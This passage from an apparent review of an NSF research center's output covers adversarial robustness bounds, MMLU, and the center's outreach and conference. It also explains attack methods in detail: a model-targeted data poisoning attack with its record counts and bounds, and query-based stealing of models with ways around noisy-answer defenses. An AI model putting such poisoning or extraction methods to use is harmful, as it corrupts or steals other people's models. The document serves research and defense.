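The main objection to these estimates is that they concern which classifiers can exist, not which ones a program can learn. The Virginia researchers turned a region into a classifier by assuming that it gives the correct answer everywhere outside the region and a wrong answer everywhere inside. Building that classifier would require already knowing all the right answers. Both papers leave open whether a learning method could find such a classifier.

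For some problems, the difficulty is purely computational. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes learning problems where a robust classifier exists and the data contains enough information to identify one. Efficient methods can find an accurate classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find a robust one. Statistical-query algorithms learn only from averages over the data, as many common training methods essentially do. The theorem shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't show that classifying photographs is one of them.

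The Virginia group itself found another gap in its estimates. A region of mistakes can have few neighbors and still be an implausible place for a trained model to fail, for example if it contains only clear pictures of one class. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, which also acknowledges the center, argued that the estimates should take the labels into account. They used a dataset in which several people had labeled each CIFAR-10 test picture, and gave each picture a score:

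label uncertainty = 1 − (share who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label "cat", and 0.8 if 60% say "cat" and 40% say "dog". It averaged below 0.1 over all test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the pictures that leading robust models got wrong. Zhang and Evans therefore considered only regions with an average of at least 0.17. This lowered their estimate of the maximum robust accuracy from 90% to about 82% for a classifier with at least 8% ordinary error. The best model at the time reached 66%, and the record has since risen to 75%.

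So ambiguous pictures account for part of the gap. But the 82% limit depends on how good the search for regions was, and a better search could raise it, just as half-spaces improved on boxes.

Two further results from 2026 suggest other causes. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved most of a conjecture about network size. If a network with one hidden layer of m units, of a common type, fits n training labels that are partly random, its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least about √(n/m), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With 50,000 examples, √(n/m) is 10 for 500 units and 1 for 50,000. Far fewer units than examples may be enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly, so that small changes to the input have small effects, takes roughly one unit per example. Robustness may therefore seem to reduce accuracy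 or require more data partly because the networks are too small.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to a mismatch between the images a network assigns to a class and the images people would. For instance, the set of images that a network confidently classifies as cats has a far higher dimension than the set of natural images that people see as cats, so an image can change in many more independent ways and still be classified as a cat. The researchers found this mismatch in several kinds of network and argued that adversarial examples will remain until training removes it. Their theoretical link between the mismatch and adversarial examples relies on a simplified model, so it is less certain than the measurements.

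## What else did the grant produce?

The center also worked on data poisoning and model theft, but it seems to have done little on generated fakes. Its Berkeley grant helped pay for MMLU, which is unrelated to attacks but became one of the most widely used tests of language models. The center's director also helped found a conference that was still running in 2026.

### Steering a model with bad data

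Most research on data poisoning starts with an attacker's goal, such as causing more mistakes overall, and looks for training data that achieves it. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who first picks a complete target model that behaves as desired, then looks for data that will make training produce it. They asked whether an attacker can reach any target this way, and how many records it takes.

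The attacker in their threat model can add records but can't change or delete existing ones, and knows all the training data and the training method. The models are simple classifiers with a convex loss, which means that training can't get stuck on a solution that only looks best from nearby. The attack adds records one at a time, each chosen to pull the model toward the target. Suya and colleagues measured the remaining distance as the largest amount by which the model's loss on any single input exceeds the target's. They proved that

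distance after T added records ≤ (R(T) + G)/(γT).

Here G is how much worse the target fits the clean data than a model trained on that data alone, and γ is a constant. R(T) grows about as fast as the logarithm of T, so the distance shrinks toward zero as the attacker adds records. A target that fits the clean data fairly well has a small G and is easier to reach.

They also proved a minimum number of records. Training produces the target only if no rival model fits the combined data better. Suppose a rival's total loss on the clean data is lower than the target's by K, and a single added record can make up at most s of that difference. Leaving aside the penalty that training puts on complicated models,

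number of added records ≥ K/s.

If K is 500 and s is 0.5, the attacker needs at least 1,000 records.

The table shows four results for one common type of linear classifier. In the first row, the model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the attacker wants it to label a particular group of low earners as high earners. The accuracy in that row is for that group only. In the other rows, the attacker wants the model to make more mistakes overall.

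| Task | Clean records | Records added | Proven minimum | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one group | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 | 98.9% | 94.6% |
| Dogs and fish, mild attack | 1,800 | 32 | 15 | 98.5% | 89.8% |
| Dogs and fish, strong attack | 1,800 | 169 | 83 | 98.5% | 71.7% |

On the income data, the attack used only about 12% more records than the minimum. On the two sets of pictures, it used about twice the minimum, so a more efficient attack may exist.

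The minimum gives a defender limited reassurance because it applies only to the particular model that the attack produced. Any model that misclassifies the low earners would serve an attacker who wants only that, and another model might take fewer records. Suya and colleagues used a rule of thumb to choose their target models and left the search for better ones to later work.

They also conceded that attackers often won't know all the training data. Their proofs don't cover deep neural networks, the large models behind most modern AI, though the researchers tried the attack on some. The center had planned to develop training methods that resist manipulation, but the researchers tested no defenses in this paper. They credit the center by name, along with another NSF grant and an Amazon award.

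### Copying a model by asking it questions

A thief who copies a model by querying it usually pays for each query, and so wants to use as few as possible. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that researchers in active learning had already studied this problem. In active learning, a program selects which examples to have labeled so that it can learn from as few labels as possible. A thief does the same by making up queries and paying for the answers.

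A learner that chooses which examples to have labeled can need far fewer labels. Suppose a model labels numbers between 0 and 1 as "low" or "high", and the learner has to find the threshold to within 0.001. With randomly chosen numbers, this takes on the order of a thousand labels. If the learner always picks the middle of the remaining range, it takes ten, because each label halves the range.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used existing active learning methods to copy linear classifiers. The largest classifier had 64 inputs, and they copied it almost exactly with 900 queries, which would cost 9 cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. The attack needed only the model's final labels. An earlier attack took fewer queries, but it also needed the numerical score behind each label, which a model's owner can withhold.

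Chandrasekaran and colleagues then looked at defenses in which the owner gives some wrong answers on purpose. If the owner flips 40% of the answers at random, the theft still takes only 36,546 queries and costs $3.65, and honest customers get wrong answers at the same 40% rate. They proved that such defenses fail whenever every query is more likely than not to get the right answer, because a thief can repeat each query and go with the majority.

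A subtler defense answers each query with a slightly different, randomly chosen model, so the answers are unreliable mainly near the boundary between the classes, where an active learner sends most of its queries. This stopped the active learning attacks. A cruder attack that averages the answers to random queries still worked, and the researchers concluded that the defense isn't secure. But it needed about 10 million queries, which would cost about $1,000 at the same price per query, and its copy was ten times less exact than the 9-cent one. A defense that makes theft more than ten thousand times as expensive may be good enough for many owners, and the researchers called this kind of defense the most promising.

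Their results are for fairly simple models. Copying a decision tree, which classifies an input by a series of yes-or-no questions, took 244,188 queries on census data and cost about $24. The copy was 80.2% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the original. They left deep neural networks for later because it is hard to work out how much each answer reveals about such a complex model. The paper acknowledges the center's grants at Wisconsin and San Diego, alongside Air Force, Army and other NSF funding.

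Later work outside the center questioned whether stealing larger models pays. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues argued that the threat is often exaggerated because the thief's costs are close to the owner's. Their example was CIFAR-10, the set of 60,000 small photographs used in the earlier tests. Paying people to label the photographs would cost $2,000 to $2,400. One attack that starts with no pictures needs 20 million queries, which would cost $2,000 at Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per query, so the thief would save little or nothing.

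A thief who already has 3,000 suitable pictures needs far fewer queries and can break even at up to 80 cents per query. But Shafran and colleagues found that in this case the thief mainly uses the stolen model to label the pictures, which another service might do for less. They also changed some models so that answers to irrelevant queries revealed little about the real task. The thief's success then depended mostly on how much relevant data he or she already had.

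This argument is strongest when labels are cheap, as they are for pictures of cats and trucks. If a medical specialist has to label each example, buying answers from someone else's model could still save a lot of money.

### Little on generated fakes

The center's work on fakes is much harder to find. Two of its members, Boneh and McDaniel, wrote an essay on the subject, *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (2019), with Andrew Grotto of Stanford and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto. They observed that machines can now at least simulate thinking and feeling, and asked what should follow from that.

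The same four people then wrote a policy brief, *Preparing for the Age of Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Boneh, Grotto and colleagues, 2020), which the center lists among its results. They argued that people who make fakes will probably stay ahead of investigators, since generated media can already fool the best forensic tools. So they called for new norms, regulations and laws to help distinguish real human behavior from malicious synthetic content.

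That is a reasonable position, but the center had also planned research on detecting fakes and defending against them. The 2022 poster by McDaniel and colleagues presents three technical results, none of which concerns generated fakes: the work on domain constraints, the work on separated data, and a way to spot abnormal inputs from the activity inside a network's layers. The center may have published technical papers on fakes elsewhere.

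### MMLU, a test of knowledge

The best-known work that credits the grant is *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which isn't about security. It introduced a test now usually called MMLU. Language models had recently caught up with people on several tests of grammar, reading and common sense. The researchers wanted to measure what models had learned from the enormous amount of text they train on, so they wrote a test more like a set of school and professional exams.

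MMLU has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, medicine and US foreign policy. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Random guessing gets about 25% right. Each prompt includes up to five sample questions with answers before the new question, and the model's answer is the option letter it gives the highest probability.

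| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| GPT-3, second-largest version | 26.0% |
| People without special training, hired online | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained to answer questions | 48.9% |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% |

Only the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, did well, and its scores varied widely by subject. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, barely better than guessing. It also did better on college medicine than on elementary mathematics. It could list the order of operations in arithmetic but gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. Its confidence also matched its accuracy poorly, differing by as much as 24 percentage points in some subjects.

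MMLU became one of the standard scores that companies publish with a new language model. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and by 2025 leading models scored around 90%, about the level estimated for experts. The best models are now hard to tell apart by their scores, especially as some of the official answers are wrong. Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a difference of a point or two between leading models may mean nothing.

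The questions have been public for years, so later models may also have seen them during training. Hendrycks and colleagues found no sign that GPT-3 had memorized the exact questions, but they could check only models available in 2020.

The center's Berkeley grant was one of several sources of support for the paper. The acknowledgements list it as "NSF Frontier Award 1804794", after two fellowships for Dan Hendrycks, one from NSF and one from Open Philanthropy. Song and Steinhardt, the center's successive leads at Berkeley, are among the seven authors.

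Five of the seven also worked on *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced ETHICS, a set of questions that test whether a model can predict common moral judgments about everyday situations. They thank the same NSF award, but the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for the dataset. Some of the ETHICS questions are also in MMLU.

Neither test measures resistance to attack. One of MMLU's 57 subjects is computer security, but a model can know what malicious software is and still be easy to fool. Models that score 90% on MMLU know far more than GPT-3, which scored 44%, but they may be no safer from the attacks that the center set out to study.

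### Outreach: what the center promised and what it delivered

Penn State listed the center's main outreach promises in 2018. The most detailed later records of their results are the 2022 poster and *Outreach & Education*, an undated page on the center's website.

| Promised in 2018 | Recorded later |
|---|---|
| A massive open online course | A YouTube webinar and a short course at another organization's summer school |
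| An annual conference | A conference held every year from 2023 |
| A joint summer school for underrepresented students, graduate students and researchers | A plan for the school, and summer camps for younger students |
| Webinars for high school girls through She++, an organization that introduces them to computer science | Work with two similar programs, Girls Who Code and AI4ALL |
| Outreach to policymakers | The deepfakes brief and two reports on AI and cybersecurity |

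The online course probably never appeared. The center's website lists the webinar, the short course and several university courses on topics such as robust statistics and the security of machine learning, but no open online course. The poster doesn't mention one either. The center would likely have advertised a finished course in both places.

It is less clear whether the center held a summer school. Its website describes one where researchers would gather for short courses on topics such as attacks during training, but gives no date or place. UC San Diego said in 2018 that its computer scientists were already involved in a summer program for underrepresented groups and were holding webinars for high school students.

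The center ran a week of training for middle and high school teachers in 2019 and gave research places to 13 undergraduates at Penn State and Virginia, six of them women. It also reported a place for one woman under "UCSD & Stanford", but didn't make clear whether that meant one in total or one at each. These are small numbers for a $10 million project, though outreach was only a minor part of it.

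The center's work with government was more prominent. In June 2019 McDaniel led a three-day workshop on AI and cybersecurity for the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy for the White House. Small (2019) reports in *Professor leads national workshop, authors cybersecurity report for White House* that the White House chose him largely because of his role in the center. That account comes from his own university, but it is plausible because the grant had made him head of a large national project on the subject.

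McDaniel wrote the workshop's report with John Launchbury of the technology company Galois, and the center dates it to 2020. The report called for research on the weaknesses of AI systems and on how people use them, and for an engineering discipline for AI like those in aviation and civil engineering. McDaniel expected policymakers to use it when setting research priorities, but the center's later summaries list only its title, not any decision it influenced. The same is true of a 2021 "vision document" on cybersecurity and machine learning, which the center credits to NSF and the DFG, Germany's main research funding agency.

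### The conference

Of the grant's promises, the annual conference has had the most lasting result. In May 2022, Papernot invited researchers to submit papers to a new conference, SaTML (*2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot, 2022). It carries the name of IEEE, a professional association of engineers. Papernot and McDaniel chaired the committee that chose the program. The first meeting took place in February 2023, more than four years after the grant began.

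Papernot was McDaniel's doctoral student at Penn State until 2018 and then moved to Toronto, which wasn't part of the center. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* credits Papernot with co-creating SaTML and chairing its first two editions. McDaniel calls himself a founding program co-chair. The center listed the conference on its poster eight months before the first meeting, but the call for papers doesn't mention the center or its grant. So it is more accurate to say that the center's director helped found SaTML than that the center ran it.

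SaTML covers attacks and defenses, as the center did, but also privacy, fairness and ways to explain a model's decisions. The third edition was in Copenhagen in April 2025, and IEEE announced the fourth for Munich in March 2026. *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*, from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, lists the 2026 program chairs as Konrad Rieck of BIFOLD and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University. Neither was among the center's leaders, so the conference no longer depends on its founders.

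### Counting papers and talks

By June 2022, McDaniel and colleagues had counted more than 50 publications and 65 keynotes and distinguished lectures. That is a little over two publications a year for each of the six universities. Many of these papers also had other sponsors. Publication doesn't show that a result is right, since the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had all appeared at leading conferences.

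The number of lectures is even harder to interpret, because a speaker can give the same talk many times. McDaniel lists ten keynotes and distinguished lectures between the start of the grant and June 2022. Nine are titled "The Challenges of Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings", some with the subtitle "A Systems Perspective". He had given a lecture with that title in February 2018, eight months before the grant began.
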